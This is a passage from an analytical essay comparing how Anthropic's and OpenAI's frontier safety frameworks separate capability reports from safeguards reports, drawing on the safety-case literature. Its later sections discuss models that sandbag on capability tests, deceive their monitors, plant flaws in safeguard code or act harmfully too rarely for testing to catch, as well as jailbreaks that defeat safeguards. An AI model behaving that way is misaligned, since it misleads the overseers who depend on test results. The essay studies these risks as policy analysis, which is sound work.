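The next premise, that findings about capabilities and safeguards go wrong for different reasons, is an inference. A company can underestimate a model's capabilities because of weak elicitation or poor test tasks, and may not discover the mistake for months. A finding about safeguards can be correct when the company makes it and wrong a week later because someone has posted a jailbreak. Users of a popular product will also spend far more effort looking for jailbreaks than any team of testers can.

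The companies' procedures are consistent with this premise. Anthropic put its capability assessments and safeguard reviews on separate schedules. OpenAI suggests safeguard measures such as how long staff take to patch a known jailbreak and how often red-teamers can open new accounts without detection, neither of which a capability test could measure.

Both companies state that a low capability finding can make the safeguards assessment unnecessary. If a model is far enough below the thresholds, Anthropic keeps its existing protections and OpenAI's advisory group may recommend "no further action". This avoids expensive red-teaming of models that pose little risk. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that none of its models so far had been capable enough to pose severe risks in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards.

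A company can justify skipping the safeguards assessment only if the model scored low when tested without safeguards. It can therefore skip the assessment for Model A. If it looked only at observed scores, it would also skip the assessment for Model B, whose safety depends entirely on its safeguards.

Finally, a company can reuse safeguards across models. OpenAI says this directly, and expects that most releases may need few new safeguards and little new testing of them. Anthropic does not, but it defined a Safeguards Report by the standard the safeguards had to meet, whereas a Capability Report was about a particular model. A later model could presumably rely on safeguards the company had already approved. If each model had a single report covering both capabilities and safeguards, staff would have to justify the same classifiers again with every release or copy the argument from the previous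 report.

### Inability and safeguards in the safety-case literature

Researchers had drawn a similar distinction before either company introduced its reports. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four categories. The paper came out in March 2024, seven months before Anthropic's policy, so the last column of this table is an inference.

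| Argument | Main claim | Nearest report |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | Capability Report |
| Control | The system could not cause a catastrophe under the existing restrictions | Safeguards Report |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Safeguards Report, where it relies on refusals |
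| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Neither |

An inability argument starts with a red team working out how people, or the AI system itself, might cause a catastrophe. The red team then designs proxy tasks that are safe to test and that any system capable of causing the catastrophe could also do. One of the paper's examples is scoring above 50% on questions about developing biological weapons. The developer has to show that the system fails these tasks even after training on human demonstrations, and that such training reliably brings out what the system can do. It also has to argue that the system will stay incapable while in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm. Anthropic's criteria for a Capability Report follow much the same steps.

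A control argument has the same structure, except that the red team must get past the developer's restrictions. Clymer and colleagues note that control arguments therefore also depend on capability tests. For example, a monitor may be adequate because the model is not clever enough to evade it. Control also requires secure weights, whereas an inability argument should hold even if the developer published them.

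This scheme differs most from the two reports in how it treats refusals. The 2024 scheme puts resistance to jailbreaks under trustworthiness, because it concerns how the model behaves, and puts classifiers and monitors under control. A Safeguards Report usually has to cover both, even though they need different evidence. For a control argument, the developer assumes that some users, and perhaps the model, are doing their best to cause harm. For a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. Clymer and colleagues thought that showing this convincingly for advanced systems would probably take fundamental research advances.

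In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments, which were the best understood, and to need other arguments once their models crossed capability thresholds. The 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues begins at this point, after capability tests have shown that the unrestricted model gives real help. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

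This literature supports making separate arguments only if they are then combined. Buhl and colleagues treat inability and control as ways of reaching a single conclusion, that the system is safe enough. A reader of a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report still has to work out whether that conclusion follows.

### Where capabilities and safeguards overlap

An argument that a model is incapable of causing unacceptable harm may still rely partly on safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model is incapable of adding unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks, "even absent any safeguards". For familiar attacks, the developer picks the easiest ways the model could help, such as raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and tests for those. No one can write such tests for attacks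 that nobody has thought of, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and on evidence that the developer will revise its argument and respond if something new turns up.

A lack of capability can also be counted as a safeguard. OpenAI's 2025 list of possible safeguards against a misaligned model (one that might cause harm on its own) includes the claim that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI wrote "not applicable" in the column for supporting safeguards because the evidence for this claim comes from a capability evaluation.

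Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is also hard to classify. OpenAI lists it as a safeguard, but a model that never learned the material will also do badly in a capability test, even with its refusals removed. In the formula, filtering lowers *u*, while most other safeguards raise *b*. A company that puts filtering in both reports might count the same protection twice.

The distinction is still useful despite these cases, because most safeguards, such as classifiers, bans and identity checks, are clearly separate from what the model can do. But the staff who write one report need to know what is in the other.

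### Safeguards have to match the capability

How strong safeguards need to be depends on how dangerous the model's capabilities are. A filter that misses one dangerous answer in twenty may be good enough for a model that saves an amateur a few hours of research, but far too weak for one that can replace an experienced virologist. On this view, it makes little sense to assess safeguards without considering the capabilities they are meant to restrict.

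The frameworks' thresholds are workable but coarse, because a model just over one threshold needs the same safeguards as a model just below the next.

Clymer and colleagues propose a finer connection, which they call an uplift model. It needs four estimates: the number of attempts to cause harm in a year (*a*), the average damage from a successful attempt (*D*), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend (*f*), and the probability that an attempt succeeds after a given time (*p*). The expected harm in a year is then:

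**R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

The developer calculates *R* twice, once for a world without its model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

Capability tests help experts to estimate *p* for someone with the unrestricted model. The safeguards tests provide *E(r)*, the time a user has to spend on evasion to get *r* requests answered. If the user would otherwise make *Q* requests a day, the two are connected by:

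**p with safeguards at time (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards at time r/Q**

Safeguards delay an attacker. Suppose someone needs answers to 100 requests and can make five a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unrestricted model. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker's chance of success after 80 days is the same as it would have been after 20 days without safeguards. Whether this delay is enough depends on how many attackers would keep going for 80 days.

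The calculation needs results from both assessments, and it also shows why the capability assessment has to come first. Even grading the safeguards test requires the unrestricted model, because graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards.

Capability also affects how quickly a developer has to react when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak, one that works on any question, suddenly defeating all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to finish their work. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would stay below the limit. If the model could take an attacker from start to finish in a few days, a month would be much too slow, however good the safeguards had been before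 the jailbreak.

The numbers are the weak part of this approach. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard for their template because they thought a quantitative one would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. Both positions are reasonable. The uplift model is a good way to find out which assumptions, such as the patience of attackers, matter most. But busy executives would probably trust a single figure for annual risk more than they should.

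### Who adds up the risk

A company could complete both reports without anyone estimating the total risk. Anthropic's 2024 deployment rule, for example, did not require staff to say how much risk remained.

Buhl and colleagues would not accept this as a safety case. In their view, a developer has to show that it followed its framework and also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, since capability thresholds are only proxies for risk. Their example of a more direct standard treats the risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

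Risks can also add up across areas. Goemans and colleagues point out that a full safety case must show that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. If a company accepted a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in each of ten unrelated areas, the overall chance would be about one in 100,000.

Safety engineers have a more general objection to dividing up the assessment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that splitting a safety case into components weakens it, because the parts of a complex system affect one another. They were criticising a proposal for a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, but their reasoning also applies to separate capability and safeguards reports, which they did not discuss. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made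 throughout development, not just because they pass tests at the end. Two reports on a finished model could easily omit how the company trained it and which safer options the company rejected.

A company can answer part of this objection by adding a step that combines the findings. OpenAI requires its Safeguards Report to assess residual risk, and its advisory group considers both reports before making a recommendation. Anthropic's executives received both kinds of report in 2024 and could have judged the residual risk themselves, but the policy did not require anyone to write that judgement down. Without a written judgement, a board member who reads two persuasive reports may assume that someone else has considered them together.

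### What a low finding and old safeguards leave unchecked

When a low capability finding exempts a model from the safeguards assessment, a great deal depends on that finding. Bowen and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases, writing that a developer need only make one convincing argument, about the model either before or after mitigation, and then "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that this misunderstands safety cases, because engineers keep reassessing a system until they retire it.

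That is a good defence of safety cases as engineers use them, but the complaint is partly justified when applied to the frameworks. Anthropic did schedule further capability tests, and its ASL-2 models had refusal training and some misuse detection. But if a Capability Report was wrong, the company would be relying on protections that nobody had shown to be adequate for a dangerous model.

Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers demonstrate a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the dangerous tasks. If a model fails even those, a modest error in the tests is unlikely to matter. If it passes the easier versions but fails the hard ones, testing the safeguards anyway would be wise.

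Reusing safeguards similarly assumes that a case made for one model will hold for the next. This assumption is safer for some safeguards than for others. Identity checks work the same way whichever model a customer uses, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer needs to test a given set of them only once. Refusals are part of the model, so the developer has to test them again whenever it trains a new model. Classifiers are in between, because the same filter can screen a new model's answers, but a more capable model may give help in forms that the filter was not trained to recognise.

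A filter that works as well as before may not be good enough for a more capable model. If it blocks 93.75% of successes, the observed score is 2.5% for a model with *u* = 40% and 5% for a model with *u* = 80%. Everything in the old Safeguards Report about the filter could still be true, even though twice as much dangerous help would get through. OpenAI partly allows for this by requiring its advisory group to consider the new model's capability along with the effectiveness of the old safeguards.

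### Models that distort the evidence

The argument assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. A model might instead deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging version of Model B could score 5% even after testers had removed its refusals. The company would then conclude that the model was like Model A and see no need for a Safeguards Report.

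A model might also undermine its safeguards, for example by deceiving the systems that monitor it or planting flaws in their code. The argument that the safeguards work would then be unreliable too. Errors in capability and safeguard findings usually have different causes, but here the same model would cause both, so agreement between the two reports would provide no reassurance.

Clymer and colleagues recommended training a model on human demonstrations of the test tasks to see whether it has abilities it did not show at first, but added that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to resist this training. OpenAI's 2025 framework proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities. If OpenAI discovers that a highly capable model is able or inclined to undermine the safeguards, the case for those safeguards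 has to hold despite that ability or inclination. These responses are sensible, but the company can apply them only after it notices the problem.

In their 2025 example, Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that the model behaves in the safeguards tests as it will in use. They defend this assumption partly by arguing that language models did not yet seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Their argument about safeguards therefore depends on a claim about capability, which a company would have to check again for every new model.

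## OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports of April 2025

OpenAI adopted the two reports on 15 April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that its "adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's updated RSP" (Responsible Scaling Policy).

The footnote belongs to a sentence listing what had given OpenAI a clearer idea of how to handle severe risks. The last item is "updated frameworks from industry peers", and OpenAI gives the two reports as an example. So OpenAI counted Anthropic's policy among its influences. In the footnote, it also used Anthropic's name for the first document, "Capability Reports", rather than its own, "Capabilities Reports".

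OpenAI did not say which features it had taken over from Anthropic, or whether its staff had already been working on something similar. "Parallels" is also a cautious word. OpenAI acknowledged influence more plainly in the next footnote, where it wrote that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The Anthropic footnote links to version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect only two weeks before OpenAI's new framework. But Anthropic had introduced the reports the previous October, so the link does not show when OpenAI picked up the idea.

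OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as" the Preparedness Scorecard, the company's 2023 table of risk scores. The separate document about safeguards was the bigger novelty.

### The Capabilities Report

OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report for every model that its framework covers. These include every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it. An older model can need a new assessment if the conditions of its use change, for example because customers can now fine-tune it or download its weights. Minor updates are covered only if the model's abilities increase unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that oversees the framework, decides unclear cases.

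The evidence comes first from automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations because it can keep running them as it releases models more often. In biology, the tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Staff compare the scores with indicative thresholds they chose beforehand, then compile the results into the report, along with anything that should affect how the group interprets them.

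The group has three main options. It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can decide that the model has not crossed a capability threshold and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, red-teaming by human experts or an assessment by an outside organisation.

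OpenAI did not specify what happens if a model's scores pass the indicative thresholds but the group doubts that it is dangerous. Since the group decides by holistic judgement, it could presumably still clear the model, perhaps after a deep dive. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, such a model counted as dangerous until staff could show otherwise.

Anthropic's staff had to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds, while OpenAI's staff only have to compile results for others to interpret. This makes OpenAI's version less likely to turn into advocacy. But because nobody at OpenAI has to argue in writing that a model is not dangerous, the group has no such argument to challenge.

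Zach Stein-Perlman, who had also criticised Anthropic's 2024 revision, pointed out in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, although the tests are meant to find an upper bound. A company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs to know what the model can't do. He suggested adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account but doesn't say how much it allows for it.

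In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He is largely right, since OpenAI planned such tests in 2023 but in 2025 mentioned further training only as an example of what it might do before releasing a model's weights. According to Stein-Perlman, however, OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise, so it may just be more honest in the new text.

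### The Safeguards Report

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI also needs a Safeguards Report. The framework lists four things that should be in it:

- The ways in which this deployment could lead to severe harm, each matched with the safeguards and security controls that address it
- Details of how well those safeguards work
- An assessment of the residual risk
- Any notable limitations of the information

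To choose the safeguards, staff start from the plausible paths to harm. Suppose one path is that an amateur uses the ordinary app to get help with a failed step in making a pathogen. Staff might pick a classifier that blocks such requests, then decide how to measure it and what result would be good enough, which OpenAI calls an "efficacy threshold". They might require it to catch 99% of the requests that red-teamers disguise. If the red-teamers worked only in English, that would go under limitations. (The 99% is invented, because OpenAI gives no figures for these thresholds in the framework.)

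Readers of a report like this can easily spot a listed path that has no safeguard, but not a path that nobody thought of. OpenAI requires staff to address only "plausible known" paths. In 2024, Anthropic's staff had to go further and argue that none of the threats they had left untested carried substantial risk.

Critics disagreed about whether this matters. OpenAI's 2023 framework had included a category for "unknown unknowns", which the 2025 version dropped. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the old approach correct, because a sufficiently capable system may find a path that its developers did not foresee. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because he thought the category had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. A category that no one can test is of little use on a scorecard, but OpenAI could still say in a Safeguards Report how hard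 it had looked for missing paths.

The kinds of safeguards that the report has to cover depend on the area of risk. These are the requirements at the High threshold:

| Area | High threshold, in brief | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
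| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |

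Surprisingly, under the last row, OpenAI could give customers a model at the High threshold for self-improvement as long as it protected the weights. Stein-Perlman was not frightened by models below this threshold, but wished that internal use of models above it triggered safeguards against misalignment.

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that they do, or ask for more evaluation of them. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or different release conditions, such as fewer users. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

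### Malicious users and misaligned models

OpenAI asks for separate safeguards against malicious users, who exploit the model to cause harm, and misaligned models, which cause harm on their own. A filter designed for one threat may do little against the other. For example, a classifier that screens customers' questions for dangerous biology would not detect an agent quietly weakening the security of OpenAI's servers.

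For each kind of threat, OpenAI lists claims that staff could try to establish. Those about malicious users concern resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring and the trustworthiness of the people with access. For a misaligned model, staff could claim any of the following:

- It cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It applies human values even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
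- Human and AI overseers would detect and stop it.
- It lacks the access it would need, for example to the internet or to credentials.

The rule for combining these claims is easy to miss. Staff have to address every known plausible path to severe harm, but one claim can be enough for each path:

**Safeguards suffice = for every known plausible path, at least one claim sufficiently addresses it**

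This relies heavily on single claims, and Stein-Perlman was very concerned about the second and third in the list above. OpenAI suggests supporting the claim about values with red-teaming and the track record of earlier deployed models. But a model with harmful goals could act on them rarely enough to pass testing. If it took a catastrophic action in one task out of a million, ten thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of catching one, while a hundred million tasks in ordinary use would produce about a hundred.

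The claims about overseers and access are more promising because they can hold even if the model is misaligned. For oversight, OpenAI suggests that red-teamers train an agent to be hostile, or play one themselves, and check that the monitors catch it. It also proposes "canary" tests, in which a model tries to get past weaker versions of the real security controls. A model that fails against those will probably fail against the real ones. Stein-Perlman thought these two approaches could be good, but expected OpenAI's actual assessments to have serious flaws.

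It is also unclear when OpenAI has to make any of these claims. The High threshold clearly triggers them only in cybersecurity. But under "long-range autonomy", OpenAI also says that a model with High capability in any tracked area might need a misalignment Safeguards Report. It calls this a "potential response", classes long-range autonomy as a research area, and does not promise to measure it for every release. Both Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz noticed the mismatch. OpenAI itself writes that several of the tracked capabilities create risks from misaligned models, so it is odd that it clearly requires the safeguards for only one.

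### When an old report is enough

OpenAI's framework applies to a deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". A new deployment might therefore fall outside the framework altogether if an earlier report already addresses its risks, which goes further than reusing one model's safeguards for the next.

OpenAI limits this exemption by naming every externally released frontier model as an example of a covered deployment, so the exemption matters mostly for smaller updates and new products. But to judge whether an old report still covers the danger, staff need to know how capable the updated model is, which they would normally learn from a Capabilities Report. If a model is derived from one below the High threshold, OpenAI assumes it needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think the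 capabilities have risen significantly.

### The final decision

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designated person, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", makes the final decision, accepts any residual risk and provides the resources for the work. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

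Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI explains that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot hold up a launch by delaying its advice. It is reasonable for a company to worry about such delays, but the wording does not require leadership to wait for a recommendation at all, or to publish a reason for going ahead without one.

OpenAI's board is the check on its leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. On paper, this is more power than Anthropic's board had in 2024, when it heard about releases in advance but had no formal veto. However, OpenAI's board is not guaranteed advance notice, so it might reverse a launch only after it has happened, which would achieve very little if the model's weights were already public.

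Changes to OpenAI's framework also go from the advisory group to leadership. At Anthropic, changes to the policy needed the board's approval. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore loosen the rules as well as decide how to apply them, though the board can step in.

### The two companies' versions compared

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Staff must argue that the model is far enough below the thresholds, or that its safeguards meet the standard | Staff compile evidence on capabilities; the advisory group must be confident in the safeguards before it recommends deployment |
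| Default when evidence about capability is unclear | Treat the model as having crossed the threshold | None stated; the group can request a deep dive |
| Unit covered | A Capability Report covers a model; a Safeguards Report covers a required standard | A Capabilities Report covers a model; a Safeguards Report covers a deployment |
| Residual risk | No separate estimate; the standard is supposed to bring risk down to an acceptable level | The Safeguards Report must assess it, and leadership must accept it |
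| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Trust first | Chief executive or a designated person, whom the board can overrule |
| Publication | Summaries of both reports on deployment, without sensitive details | Test results and reasons for deployment, plus information about safeguards beyond the High threshold; OpenAI may redact or summarise |

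Anthropic used its Safeguards Report to judge whether the safeguards met a standard it had fixed in advance. The most important change is that OpenAI uses its own to judge how much risk remains in a particular deployment and whether that risk is low enough.

OpenAI's question is better in principle. If one model had barely passed a threshold and another had passed it by a wide margin, Anthropic would have held both to the same standard until the stronger one approached the next set of thresholds. OpenAI's advisory group has to consider the level of capability, so it could accept safeguards for the weaker model that it would reject for the stronger one. It could also accept lighter safeguards for a release to a few vetted laboratories than for a release to everyone, although Anthropic made some allowance for trusted users too.

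But a fixed standard is easier to fail. If Anthropic's staff had no plan for fixing jailbreaks quickly, a board member could cite the unmet criterion. At OpenAI, the group might accept the same gap if it thought other safeguards made up for it, and a board member who disagreed would have no written criterion to cite.

The contrast is only partial, because some of Anthropic's criteria also called for judgements about risk. On security, it is nearly reversed. OpenAI lists practices it will require at the High threshold, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. Anthropic had also named the attackers it meant to stop and those it did not. Stein-Perlman wanted OpenAI to do the same, because a list of good practices doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights.

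### The marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and then meet the three conditions described earlier, which cover overall risk, public disclosure and staying more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise to remain more protective than the other company.

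OpenAI's clause drew much of the press criticism. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that it foreshadowed a race to the bottom. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This makes the clause sound broader than it is. It covers models at the Critical threshold, but it permits weaker safeguards only under certain conditions, and a rival's release alone does not make OpenAI's release acceptable. The article quotes the sentence from OpenAI's announcement about adjusting its requirements but omits the next one, which lists the conditions.

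Fortune also misleadingly contrasts OpenAI's willingness to release "high risk" models with its earlier refusal to release anything above "medium". The old limit applied to a model's score *after* safeguards, while the new High threshold describes its capability *before* them. The old rules therefore also allowed OpenAI to release a highly capable model with good enough safeguards. Mowshowitz called the new rule a large retreat but then concluded, for much the same reason, that it was not a functional change.

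Stein-Perlman liked the clause. He did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's, but thought a promise to say publicly that it was doing so, and to share supporting information, was better than no promise. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

A less prominent provision may matter more. Whenever the advisory group judges safeguards, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' protections. The three conditions do not apply here, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because similar models are already available, and treat this as ordinary judgement rather than an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce. OpenAI does not explain how to tell the two apart.

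### Whether the reports would be public

Some readers thought OpenAI had promised to publish both reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) told them that OpenAI would "begin publishing Safeguards Reports" and planned to release both reports with each new model.

OpenAI promised less than this. In the announcement, it said it would continue to publish its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier model. That statement comes directly after a paragraph about the two reports, which may explain the mistake. In the framework itself, OpenAI promises only information about the tests, the decision and, for models beyond the High threshold, the safeguards, and only for "major deployments".

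The difference matters because OpenAI clearly promises to publish only one of the four required parts of a Safeguards Report, the description of the safeguards. It does not specifically commit to publishing its assessment of residual risk or the limitations of its evidence, which an outside critic would most want to read. These might appear among the reasons for deployment, but OpenAI can redact or summarise those. Anthropic's 2024 promise was also for summaries, but it explicitly covered both reports.

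The 2025 framework also made outside checks more conditional. In 2023 OpenAI had promised that qualified independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations. Under the 2025 framework, outside testing takes place if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Stein-Perlman called this weaker but more honest because, he said, OpenAI had never kept the earlier promise.

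### Persuasion and the choice of risks

The two reports cover only the risks that OpenAI chooses to track. Each risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what was possible with 2021 tools, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, one of the four areas in 2023, did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI moved it to its usage policies and its investigations of misuse.

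Several experts told Fortune that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. An unnamed AI safety researcher thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Mowshowitz objected to the last criterion because a harm that is reversible in theory may not be reversible in practice if the model has persuaded the people who would have to reverse it.

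The requirement that a risk be measurable is also somewhat questionable. It makes sense for a Capabilities Report, which has to contain test results, but how easy a danger is to measure has nothing to do with how bad it is.

### How much assurance is enough

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by how firmly they bind leadership, the advisory group and the board committee. A provision might allow something, encourage it, request it, or demand it in a way that no one can work around. The paper concludes that OpenAI requests some evaluations and safeguards but demands none.

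Two of their points are weak. They note that the framework is only a PDF file, but this is equally true of every voluntary policy, including Anthropic's. They also say that removing the "medium" level encourages OpenAI to release models at that level, but OpenAI had always allowed this. Their point about the chief executive is much stronger. If one person appoints the advisers, funds their work and can proceed without them, the reports inform that person's decision but do not constrain it, unless the board intervenes.

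Stein-Perlman thought the new framework was clearly better organised than the old one and showed a better understanding of how capability tests and safeguards fit together. His main complaint, which would apply even if OpenAI had a more independent decision-maker, was that OpenAI does not say what level of assurance is enough. Safeguards at the High threshold must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but as he observed on AI Lab Watch, that would describe what any dangerous model needs equally well. The thresholds are also vague, since it is unclear whether a model counts as High in biology if it enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or only if it enables all of them.

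Suppose that a Safeguards Report lists ten paths to severe harm, and that staff are 99% confident that the safeguards for each path will hold. If the safeguards for each path hold or fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is about 90%. With 95% confidence in each, it is about 60%. An advisory group could call either figure sufficient without breaking any rule in the framework.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered this criticism directly. The closest thing to an answer is its promise of "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" the risks, in an announcement published the same day as Stein-Perlman's review. The framework describes a more thorough procedure than the one from 2023 and has an appendix of possible safeguards and ways to test them. But OpenAI calls these examples illustrative, says many of the techniques need further research, and never defines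 "sufficiently minimize."

Anthropic set no pass mark in its red-teaming on the ground that the right level for one safeguard depends on how good the others are. The same argument could be used to defend OpenAI's omission, and it is a fair reason not to publish a universal number in advance. But by the time of a launch, OpenAI should have set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and measured the result against it, so the argument is a poor reason to withhold the numbers afterwards.

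## What happened when a dangerous capability could not be ruled out

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, the same month it adopted the two reports. Its Safety Advisory Group judged both models below the High threshold in all three risk areas, and OpenAI wrote in their system card that they "did not trigger a Safeguards Report".

OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On a test of practical knowledge usually learned in a laboratory, both models scored above 63%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert with a PhD. Neither scored above 80%, the score OpenAI got by counting the most common answer among a group of experts. When OpenAI asked the models to fix faulty laboratory protocols, every version scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%.

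The cybersecurity results were less worrying. Given twelve attempts at each task, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges and o4-mini solved 41%. But even with hints, neither could break into a simulated network for a small online shop unless the testers gave them part of the code.

OpenAI had put protections in place anyway and described them in the system card, but did not have to show that they were sufficient. The protections did make a difference, since versions of the models without refusals scored above 20% on questions about each of the five stages of creating a biological threat, while the released versions refused every question about operational planning.

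### Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic followed the default in its 2024 policy and released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next standard, ASL-4, and that its companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, needed ASL-3.

Anthropic explained that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model gets to a threshold. It added that applying the higher standard early "simplifies model releases". It does, partly because the company no longer has to finish the capability assessment before launch.

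Anthropic could take this precaution because the safeguards were nearly ready. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. The safeguards mainly targeted universal jailbreaks. Anthropic used classifiers to block dangerous answers as the model wrote them and stronger classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards. It exempted some users from the blocking.

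Anthropic listed better protection against sophisticated insiders among its future security improvements. Earlier that month, it had removed such insiders from the attackers covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard. Opus 4 could therefore meet the standard even though Anthropic still wanted to fix this weakness.

Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional". A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, so there is no difference for users. But if a company says a model has crossed a threshold, others can dispute the claim, and withdrawing it would be awkward. A company that says only that it cannot rule this out can more easily lift the safeguards later.

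### OpenAI adopts the same default

When the evidence about a capability was unclear, OpenAI's 2025 framework let the advisory group ask for deeper research, but it set no default for a model whose status remained in doubt. In July 2025, the company did the same as Anthropic and treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as past a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence.

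The same document explains why this happens. Some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but passing them does not show that a model has it. For example, someone who cannot fix a faulty protocol probably cannot make a pathogen, but many people who can fix one could not make a pathogen either. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the company must either run slow, expensive laboratory studies or assume that the model has the capability.

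Something similar happened in cybersecurity. In December 2025, Coulton reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a high risk. In February 2026, the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, as High.

More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still called its High classification in biology precautionary. These are the results for its Astra model, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

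| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
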